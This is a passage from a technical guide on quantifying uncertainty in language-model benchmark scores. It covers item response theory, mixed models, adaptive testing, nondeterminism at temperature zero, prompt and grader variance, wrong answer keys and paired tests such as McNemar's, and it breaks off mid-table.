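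If all items are equal, IRT adds nothing to the ordinary interval for Model A, so any gain has to come from knowing how the items differ. Suppose Model A gets 80% right on 500 items of equal difficulty, each with a discrimination of 1. Its estimated ability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above the difficulty. The information is 80, which gives a standard error of 0.11. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back to accuracy gives 76.3% to 83.3%, the same as Wilson's interval to one decimal place.

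### What a probability means when the answer never changes

IRT can assign Model A an 80% chance of answering an item correctly even though the model, run deterministically, will always get it right or always get it wrong. In *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, Holland (1990) contrasts two readings of such a probability. On the "stochastic subject" reading, it is how often one test taker would answer the item correctly if they could meet it repeatedly with no memory of it. On the random-sampling reading, it is the share of test takers with a given ability who answer the item correctly. Each of them could be perfectly consistent, and the chance would come entirely from which of them was sampled.

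An evaluator can repeat a question to a language model with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with people, and the result depends on the temperature. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) adopts the stochastic-subject reading, attributing the probability to an intrinsic random process in the model and likening a scale parameter in its formula to temperature. Under this analogy, the smooth curve becomes a step at temperature zero, so a model gets every item whose difficulty is below its ability right and every harder item wrong. Louis Guttman proposed this deterministic model in the 1940s. Under Guttman's model, the better of two test takers gets right everything that the worse one does. Model B has the higher score but fails 20 questions that Model A answers correctly, so the step function is wrong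 for these two models, even though neither ever changes an answer.

The random-sampling reading passes this test because models of equal ability can miss different items, but it describes a group of models. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) defends a similar view of psychometric models in general, in which differences in ability may explain why test takers' scores differ without playing any causal role within one individual. He is replying to Weinberger, who holds that a cause of differences between individuals must also work within them. On this reading, the 0.11 for Model A describes how much estimates would vary among models of the same ability, which is not what an evaluator who has to decide about Model A is asking.

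More usefully, P can be interpreted as the share of all questions of a given difficulty that a greedy model answers correctly. The randomness then comes from which questions of that difficulty ended up in the benchmark, as in the basic formula for accuracy, and the standard error applies to this one model. This interpretation is open to the same objection as that formula, that nobody drew the questions at random.

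### Mixed models and the NIST study

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) accounts for the sampling of items. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal θₖ + βᵢ, as in the Rasch model with easiness in place of difficulty, but the analyst treats the βᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The quantity of interest is generalized accuracy, the average of P over that distribution. If θ = 2 and τ = 2, a language model has an 88% chance of success on an item of average easiness but a generalized accuracy of only about 77.5%, because harder items lower its chance of success more than easier items raise it.

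Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to their 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a set of exam questions in several languages. On GPQA-Diamond, averaging several trials per question gave narrower intervals than the simple average, and the GLMM narrowed them further. The scores stayed similar across the three methods.

The last improvement depends on the simple model's assumptions that question difficulty is normally distributed and has the same effect on every language model. If language models have individual strengths and weaknesses, the second assumption fails, and the intervals can be too narrow. NIST points out that GLMMs, unlike an average, offer some means of checking such assumptions.

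The item estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for these models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

An evaluator can estimate difficulties like these from one answer from each model to each question, provided that enough models took the test. Directly measuring how variance divides between and within questions requires repeated sampled answers. The 22 models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across table questions.

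Software will still print a within-question variance for a table of greedy answers, because the formula P(1 − P) gives one for every cell. With greedy data, that number reflects disagreement among models with the same estimated ability. It does not measure inconsistency within a model, because each model would give the same answers if the test were rerun. With only one model and one answer per question, even the fit breaks down, because no estimate of τ² could distinguish Model C from Model D.

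### Small evaluations and partial pooling

Agent evaluations often have so few results per task that separate estimates are almost useless. A hierarchical Bayesian model helps by treating the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the tasks together. This moves each task's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the task has less data, an effect called partial pooling.

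Suppose an agent's results on many tasks suggest success rates distributed as Beta(6, 4), with an average of 60%. The agent then succeeds in all five attempts at a new task, so the raw estimate is 100%. With Beta(6, 4) as the prior, the posterior is Beta(11, 4), with an average of 73% and a 95% interval from 49% to 92%. With a uniform prior, the interval would run from 54% to nearly 100%.

Pooling a new task with the rest is sensible if nothing known in advance suggests that it is easier or harder. If the task is of a different kind, pooling pulls its estimate in the wrong direction. A few tasks also provide little information about how much success rates vary, so the analyst's prior for that variation largely determines how far the estimates move. With greedy decoding, the analyst should count five identical attempts as one observation.

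### Choosing questions by their information

A question is most informative when its difficulty matches a model's ability, so a test that adapts to each model can be shorter. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which comes from computerized school testing. The researchers fitted two-parameter models to the published results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. To test a new model, the program selects the question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, scores the answer, updates the estimate and repeats until it has used a set number of questions.

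The researchers tried this on checkpoints saved during the training of six language models. They judged precision by how much a model's score fluctuated between checkpoints relative to its overall gain, and validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same capability.

| Questions per benchmark | Jumpiness, earlier method | Jumpiness, adaptive | Rank error, earlier method | Rank error, adaptive |
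|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 143 | 17.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

The earlier methods, which differ between rows, pick a fixed subset of questions. Adaptive testing gave much smoother curves at every size, but its advantage in predicting ranks had almost disappeared by 143 questions. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better validity to the IRT scale and the smoothness to the adaptive choice of questions.

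The smoothness of a training curve does not provide a confidence interval for its scores. Wang objects that such curves leave out the noise from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint is tested on the same benchmark. Adaptive testing gives different checkpoints different questions, but they all come from the same bank. The standard error 1/√I also assumes that the item parameters are known, although they are estimated from 102 models.

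### Finding wrong answer keys

Comparing results from many models can reveal an error in the answer key. If the key is correct for an item, stronger models should agree with it more often than weaker ones, so an item that stronger models fail more often is worth checking. A single model's results cannot reveal such an error, because a right answer marked wrong is scored zero like any other wrong answer.

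Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test on 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model,

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

in which c is the success rate of a very weak model, for example from guessing, and d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one. They first estimated the models' abilities from items that fitted the general ranking. For each item they then fitted the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared the likelihoods. The second curve fits better when the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises.

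Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys. Of all the items the method flagged, 81% were either wrong or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Some errors had passed unchanged from an older data set into newer benchmarks built on it.

Strong language models produced the reference labels for these percentages, and GPT-5.4 combined their judgments, so errors that leading models share would make the method look better than it is. IRT improves the list, but a maintainer could find most of the obvious errors without it, using a simple table of results. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200.

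### Equal scores from different items

The Rasch and two-parameter models both imply that an abler model has a better chance on every single item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, tested a model without that restriction on 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. It places each model and each item at a point on a two-dimensional map:

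ln(P/(1 − P)) = θₖ + βᵢ − distance(model k, item i).

Two models with equal overall performance can therefore lie near different items and do well on different ones.

On the map, items with the same correct answer were often close together. The 250 questions of one navigation task split into two groups, the 145 with the answer "No" and the 105 with the answer "Yes". In a separate study of 18 models on four benchmarks, the grouping was stronger when the evaluator compared the probabilities of option labels such as A and B than when it compared the text of the options. Part of the interaction therefore comes from how an evaluation presents and scores the answers, as well as from the models' knowledge.

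Luo and colleagues then estimated each model's tendency to do better on items with a particular correct answer. Removing the effect of this tendency moved two models hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions, although their totals were within 14 correct answers of each other. With 1,348 models, many with similar scores, a modest change in score can shift a model's rank a long way. The calculation also held all other estimates fixed, so it shows how much the ranking depends on answer preferences but does not establish a correct order.

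Such preferences also matter for a confidence interval. Suppose a model gets 95% of the "No" questions in the navigation task right and 60% of the "Yes" questions. It scores 80.3% on the existing mix, but its expected score on an edition with equal numbers of each is 77.5%. The two groups are clusters if the mix could change between editions, and strata if the design fixes the mix.

### Noisy answers and related models

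Wang doubts that item response theory (IRT) can reveal much about individual questions when models' answers are noisy. Wang cites two earlier studies, one by Madaan and colleagues and one that Wang co-wrote, in which IRT did not work well on language model results. Wang argues that when the answers are very noisy, a small number of questions cannot give a reliable signal, and an analyst cannot reliably attribute the noise to a particular question.

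Wang finds that a model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is its average accuracy. The variance of that distribution is p(1 − p)/2, so about half the variance of a single sampled answer would come from chance differences between repeated answers to the same question. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but there is still only one right-or-wrong result per model for each question. Even if the Rasch model fits and all the abilities are known, an item that half of the models answer correctly has a standard error of 0.43 for its difficulty with 22 models and 0.20 with 102. An item's discrimination, which is how sharply success changes with ability, is harder to estimate.

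Hofmann and colleagues also cite Madaan's study for the finding that methods of shrinking benchmarks can increase the variance between training runs. Their results are compatible with that finding, since they credit the smoother curves to adaptive selection and not to the IRT scale. IRT can therefore help choose among thousands of items even if it is unreliable about any single item.

Discrimination may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted IRT models separately to each language version of two translated benchmarks, using just over 100 language models. On the mathematics benchmark MGSM, the average rank correlation between languages was about 0.5 for item difficulty but only 0.1 for discrimination. The more complex IRT models fitted the data better within most languages and subjects but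 were worse for choosing questions. Dhar and colleagues tested this by keeping the most informative half of each part of Global MMLU and ranking language models left out of the fitting. The median correlation between the shortened test's ranking and the full test's was 1.00 for the one-parameter model, 0.83 for the two-parameter model and 0.69 for a three-parameter model with guessing. The one-parameter model is therefore the safer choice for a benchmark whose questions or languages will change.

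Adding models from a leaderboard improves the precision of item estimates less than adding independent models would, because many entries are variants of the same few originals. Suppose 1,000 entries consist of 50 families of 20 models each, and the errors of two models in a family on a given item have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability and difficulty. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 entries provide about as much information about an item's difficulty as 95 unrelated models would. Qu and colleagues used faster software to analyse 2,211 leaderboard models after a standard program failed to converge on four of six benchmarks, but faster computation does not remove the dependence between related models.

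Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes near-duplicates, but it can also exclude unrelated models, because two models will agree on most items if the same ones are easy for both. Dhar and colleagues checked their estimates by fitting the two- and three-parameter models to separate halves of their set of language models and found strong agreement. This check can make the estimates look more reliable than they are when closely related models end up in different halves. Keeping each family in one half would show whether the item estimates hold for models of a different origin.

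## Variation that one run cannot show

Every interval so far takes Model A's column of zeros and ones as given. With another prompt, another server or another rule for reading the answers, the same model could have produced a different column for the same 500 questions. One run shows none of this variation. The ordinary standard error still allows for changes that flip scores independently across questions, but not for changes that move many scores in the same direction.

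### Independent flips and shared shifts

Suppose Model A's greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable, and on 40 of the 500 questions two answers, one of them right, are so close in probability that each rerun picks between them like a coin toss. The number of right answers among those 40 has a variance of 40 × 1/4 = 10, so the score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of √10/500, or 0.63 percentage points.

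The standard error of 1.79 points is calculated from p(1 − p), which already includes random variation within questions, so an evaluator who added that variation separately would count it twice. The coin tosses account for 0.02 of the variance of 0.16 per question. The clustered standard error includes them too, because they add to the variation in the passage totals.

A new prompt format, by contrast, may raise or lower the chance of success on many questions at once. Write δ for the effect of the chosen setting on the whole score. Suppose that δ averages zero over all the settings the evaluator might reasonably have chosen, and has variance τ² (tau squared). The score is then

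s̄ = p + δ + e,

where p is now the accuracy averaged over those settings and e is the error from the choice of questions and from independent flips. If the choice of setting has nothing to do with the choice of questions, the variances add:

Var(s̄) = SE² + τ².

More questions shrink SE² but not τ², because the same δ applies to all of them. The analyst also cannot detect δ in the column of scores, because the formulas use each score's deviation from the run's own average, and δ shifts that average too. In effect, the whole run is a single cluster, which gives no information about variation between clusters.

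If τ is 2 points, Model A's clustered standard error rises from 2.65 to √(2.65² + 2²) = 3.32 points, and its 95% interval widens from 74.8%–85.2% to 73.5%–86.5%. Leaving τ out understates the uncertainty more on larger benchmarks.

| Passages | Questions | Clustered standard error | With τ = 2 points | Actual coverage of a 95% interval that omits τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 2.65 points | 3.32 points | 88% |
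| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.84 points | 2.17 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.27 points | 2.02 points | 20% |

The interval needs to include τ if the claim is about how well Model A reads, because the prompt's punctuation isn't part of reading ability, but not if the claim is only about Model A with one published prompt on one named server. τ is undefined until someone decides which settings count as reasonable, and two evaluators may disagree about that.

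### Why temperature zero does not always repeat

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next.

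Under greedy decoding, such an error matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise directly and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so many near-ties occur, and an early divergence can change the answer.

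The order of additions usually changes because other people are using the same server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor gets the same result to the last bit when it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data. But a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and Willison (2025) quotes the article's explanation that the batch size varies with the server's load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers.

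Software can keep the order of arithmetic operations the same for every batch size. *GYROval* cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts with ordinary software and a single text with batch-invariant software. The fix reduced the server's throughput by about a third, and companies that offer models over the internet do not currently guarantee determinism. The fix also does not help an evaluator who switches number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a remedy for that case that brings the outputs closer together without guaranteeing that they match.

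Some runs labelled "temperature zero" don't use greedy decoding. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no temperature control. Akimitsu found that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, but that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. DeepSeek's documentation says its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. An evaluator who gets no error message may therefore have sampled answers without knowing it.

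### How far repeated runs differ

Two studies from 2024 measured this variation in hosted models. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs were 5 to 15 points apart. The paper also reports a gap of about 70 points between the share of questions answered correctly in at least one run and the share answered correctly in all ten, but no two runs differed by that much. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without speed optimizations, its answers did not change.

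Independent flips on individual questions could produce most of a 15-point range, without a shift shared across questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only 50 of the 100 college mathematics questions. If each of the other 50 were independently right half the time, the score would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and ten runs would typically span about 11 points. The basic standard error for a score of 70% on 100 questions is 4.6 points, so it already covers variation of that size. However, Atil and colleagues found that scores over 20 runs were far from normally distributed, which independent flips alone would not explain.

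Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, repeated two tests of compass directions up to 30 times on six models. One test had 100 questions and the other 5,760. No combination of settings made every model deterministic, though one that ran on a laptop always repeated itself. The researchers recommend a prediction interval, a range for the average of a future set of runs:

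x̄ ± t × s × √(1/k + 1/k′),

where s is the standard deviation between runs, k is the number of runs so far, k′ is the number in the future set and t comes from the t distribution. At temperature zero, three runs were usually enough for an interval less than one point wide. The interval describes reruns of the same questions, so it cannot replace the item-based one.

They also found a small but statistically significant difference between two interfaces to the same model. Over 90 runs each, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 83.3% on the short test through Microsoft's interface and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a difference of less than one question in 100.

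In 2025 experiments, Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of hardware. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
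|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

FP32, a 32-bit format, removed nearly all of the variation, and Yuan and colleagues recommend it to anyone who reports a single greedy run. Even if each of the 30 answers on AIME'24 were independently right or wrong with equal probability, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so the 9.15 in the first row may include a shift shared across problems. However, the 9.15 is estimated from 12 configurations, and the true figure could be as low as 6.5. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the variation is close to or below the basic standard error, which is 1.3 points for a score of 90%.

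*What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) compared two greedy runs, with batch sizes of 96 and 32, on 24 combinations of model and task. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point on 21 of them. The largest gap was 6.5 percentage points, or nine questions out of 139.

Changing the software that runs a model can affect its score more than changing the batch does. Verma reports a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five of these programs, with the same weights, prompts, decoding and hardware. The basic standard error on GSM8K is at most 1.4 points, so answers flipping independently of one another cannot account for the spread. Some of the spread came from default settings that a user could correct.

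### Measured gaps between greedy and sampled accuracy

τ does not include the bias from using greedy accuracy to estimate sampled accuracy, because the gap between the two has the same sign each time the evaluator repeats the test.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the tasks tested. On the longer test by Blackwell and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 55% with default settings to 59% at temperature zero with a fixed seed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, compared with the 25% expected if temperature made no difference. The gaps were small, however. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap between the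 best and worst temperatures was 2 points, and some of that is noise, since the best of four scores is partly luck.

Few comparable results exist for reasoning models, largely because many of them do not allow greedy decoding. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested two models on a very hard set of problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% at temperature 1 and 3% at temperature zero, and OSS-120B scored 3% at both. Scores this close to zero leave little room for a difference between temperatures. Evaluators can't use any of these studies to correct their own scores, because the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the model and the task.

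### Prompt wording and format

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of eight well-known benchmarks without changing their meaning. The alterations included typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. Human and automated judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows how many points three of the models lost under the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

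| Model | Changes to words | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are unsuitable as values of τ because they are worst cases, and because a question with typos is not an equally good version of the original. Typos nearly always lower the score, so the clean benchmark is biased upwards for anyone whose users make many of them.

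Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the zeros and ones into between-question and within-question parts, and found that altered prompts could account for up to half of the total variance. That share cannot be converted into τ either. Half of Model A's variance would be 0.08. If the alterations moved every question's chance of success together, τ would be √0.08, or 28 points. If they flipped questions independently in both directions, τ would be zero and the ordinary standard error would need no correction. Telling the two cases apart requires the average score for each prompt. Each prompt was also run only once, so the within-question part includes any random variation in the answers.

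When the prompts are all sensible, τ can be small. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on MMLU's exam questions, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. The standard deviation of the four scores is between 0.6 and 0.8 points, depending on the two middle scores. A τ of that size would raise Model A's clustered standard error only from 2.65 to about 2.74.

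Messing excluded a fifth wording. It did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many answers ran past the length limit. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished answers wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which settings are legitimate before estimating τ. Messing requires all variants to have the same task, answer format and scoring method.

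### Answer extraction and automated graders

Verma's three ways of finding the final number in the same text gave scores almost 36 points apart. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in the published code for FLARE, a set of financial tasks. FLARE's code returns the first entry in its list of possible labels that appears anywhere in the answer, while the lm-evaluation-harness returns the label that appears earliest in the answer. For the answer "negative rather than positive", FLARE's code would return "positive" if that label came first in its list, and the harness would return "negative".

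The two rules gave scores that differed by up to 42 points on identical text. In a task of classifying financial news as positive, negative or neutral, always guessing the most common label scores 59.5%. Four of seven models scored below that level under one rule and above it under the other. Leaderboards do not show which rule produced their scores.

Unlike most hidden variation, this kind can be detected in a single run. Cao and colleagues count the answers that contain at least two labels, one of them correct. Whether these are scored as correct depends on the rule used to pick a label from the text, but all such rules score the rest the same way. If Model A had given 390 answers that were right under every rule and 15 whose scoring depended on the rule, its score could be anything from 78% to 81%. The evaluator should also count the answers that contain no label, since in four of the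 ten cases where all the rules agreed, they did so only because there was almost nothing to extract.

A language model that grades answers also shifts all the scores in the same direction, because a lenient grader is lenient on every question. Messing had three models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt contributed less than 0.5%. He estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

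In another experiment, three language models judged 4,676 contests between chatbots, each using five prompts. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the true value and computed ordinary 95% intervals from one combination at a time. Coverage was reasonable with 100 contests but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result from a single judge and prompt.

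### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer scores zero however often the evaluator repeats the run. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, with the same accuracy on questions with right and wrong keys. If its answers never match a wrong key, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.3%. On 500 questions, the usual margin of error is 2.6 points, so the interval around the expected score excludes the model's true accuracy of 95%.

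Wrong answer keys can distort measures of reliability even more than they distort accuracy. Princeton researchers ran 14 models on agent tasks, five times per task, and described the results in the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Some of the keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, were wrong, so an agent that solved one of those tasks and was confident of it appeared overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, the agents' measured ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case.

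The number of wrong answer keys limits the bias, because correcting one key changes the score by at most one question. If 15 of the 500 keys are wrong, Model A's corrected score lies between 77% and 83%. An evaluator can estimate the number of errors by having experts check a random sample of keys, or look for the wrong keys with the item-response methods that compare many models. This range should appear beside the confidence interval rather than be included in the standard error, because the effects of wrong keys do not average out to zero.

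### Estimating the shared shift from a subset

Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from. For Model A, the evaluator could draw one question at random from each of the 100 passages and run them under five settings, including the original. That takes 400 new answers, fewer than the original run required. The evaluator should choose the settings before seeing any results and use the same questions in all of them, so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

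Suppose the five scores are 78%, 79%, 81%, 83% and 84%. Their average is 81% and their variance, with a divisor of four, is 26/4 = 6.5 squared points. Some of this comes from independent flips, which would make the scores differ even if τ were zero. On average,

variance of the K setting scores = τ² + σ_r²/m,

where m is the number of questions in the subset and σ_r² is the variance that remains after allowing for each question's difficulty and each setting's average.

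The evaluator estimates σ_r² from how often the result for a question changed between settings. Suppose 88 questions had the same result in all five settings, 11 split four to one, and one split three to two. For a question answered correctly in c of the five settings, the sum of squared deviations from its own average is c(5 − c)/5. This is 0.8 for a four-to-one split and 1.2 for a three-to-two split, so the total is 11 × 0.8 + 1.2 = 10.0. Differences between the settings' averages account for 100 × 0.0026 = 0.26 of this total. Dividing the remaining 9.74 by (100 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 396 gives σ_r² = 0.0246.

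With 100 questions, independent flips therefore contribute 0.0246/100, or about 2.5 squared points. Subtracting this gives τ² = 6.5 − 2.5 = 4.0, so τ is 2 points. The evaluator adds only the shared part, τ², to the clustered variance from the full run, which gives the standard error of 3.32 points. If the difference is negative, the estimate of τ is zero.

Five settings give a very rough estimate of τ. Assuming normally distributed shifts, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 7 points. Twenty settings with the same spread would narrow it to between 1.1 and 3.4 points, whereas adding questions under the same five settings would help much less. An evaluator who can run the whole benchmark under all K settings can publish the average instead, which reduces the shared part of the variance from τ² to τ²/K.

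Some choices have too few options, or are made too deliberately, to treat as random draws. A variance computed from only two extraction rules or two graders is almost meaningless, and publishing both scores is clearer. Messing likewise treats the grading model and the temperature as fixed choices.

### When no rerun is possible

An evaluator who has only the saved answers can still rescore them with a second extraction rule, which is free, or with a second grader. Counting the answers that reached the length limit is also useful. In Verma's experiments with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of the answers, and accuracy was 51.6%. With a limit of 512 tokens, 3% were cut off and accuracy was 92.0%.

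The effect of a different prompt or server is unknown, but the evaluator can compute the interval for several values of τ to show how much it would matter. The values below include the rough figure from Messing's four MMLU prompts and his 3.5-point estimate, for Terminal-Bench, of how much the surrounding agent software favours one model over another.

| Assumed τ | Standard error | 95% interval for Model A |
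|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 points | 74.8% to 85.2% |
| 0.7 points | 2.74 points | 74.6% to 85.4% |
| 2 points | 3.32 points | 73.5% to 86.5% |
| 3.5 points | 4.39 points | 71.4% to 88.6% |

If the evaluator publishes only the first row, they should state beside it that the interval applies to one setting and excludes variation between settings. They should also list the model version, provider, date, software, number format, batch size, prompt, length limit and extraction rule in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run.

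## Comparing models and judging a reported lead

Model B got 83% of the 500 questions right and Model A got 80%. Their separate 95% intervals overlap by almost four points, but that doesn't settle whether B is better. Both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels in the difference between them. Any other effect that shifts both scores equally, such as lenient grading, also cancels.

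### Differences question by question

An analyst who has only the two published scores can treat them as independent and add their variances. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1.79² + 1.68²) = 2.45 points,

and z, the lead divided by its standard error, is 3/2.45 = 1.22. Two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and by convention analysts call a difference significant when it is below 5%.

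With the answers to each question, the analyst can do better. Let d be 1 on a question that only B got right, −1 on a question that only A got right, and 0 on the rest. The average of d is (35 − 20)/500, or 3 points. Since d² is 1 on the 55 discordant questions and 0 elsewhere, the variance of d is 55/500 − 0.03² = 0.1091, and the standard error of its average is

√(0.1091/500) = 1.48 points.

Now z is 2.03, the p-value is 0.042, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points. Miller shows how the two calculations are related:

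SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two columns of scores. For A and B it is 0.64. When two models have equal variances, a correlation of 1/2 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but its own figures, 1/6 minus twice 1/24, give 1/12, which is half.)

Miller asks authors to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations, because the totals alone don't determine how uncertain the difference between two models is. If two models score 80% and 83% on 500 questions, there could be anywhere from 15 discordant questions, which gives a z of 3.9, to 185, which gives a z of 1.1.

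### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions. If A and B are equally good, each is as likely to favour A as B, so the 55 questions behave like 55 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 35 or more heads is 2.9%. The test doubles this because A could have been the one ahead, which gives a p-value of 0.058.

The paired standard error gave a p-value of 0.042 from the same counts, below the 5% threshold, while the exact test gave 0.058. They differ mainly because counts are whole numbers. With 55 questions, the next split after 35 to 20 is 36 to 19, which has an exact p-value of 0.030. The exact test at the 5% level therefore rejects only for a split of 36 to 19 or wider, which happens 3.0% of the time when the models are equal. The normal approximation treats the counts as continuous. The mid-p-value is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed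 split, and it gives 0.044. An analyst should choose one of these methods before seeing the data, and the difference between 0.042 and 0.058 should not change anyone's opinion of Model B.

The choice of method matters more when only a handful of items are discordant. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared two rules for picking the best of 32 candidate solutions and counted how often deleting a reasoning step from one candidate changed the pick. On 397 school mathematics problems, the rules differed in five cases, always in the same direction. The bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 2.5 points and excluded zero, but the exact p-value was 0.0625. The data contained no case in the other direction, so no resample could contain one. Five coin tosses all land the same way 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so an exact test needs at least six discordant items to reach the 5%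 level. On a second set of 302 problems, the split was seven to one, and again the bootstrap interval excluded zero while the exact test gave 0.07. Zheng reasonably reports both results as sensitive to the method. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the paired standard error and the exact test agree when there are many discordant items.

### Differences that share a passage

All of these calculations treat the 500 questions as independent. Suppose the 55 discordant questions fall on the 100 passages as follows.

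| B's right answers minus A's on the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| +3 | 1 |
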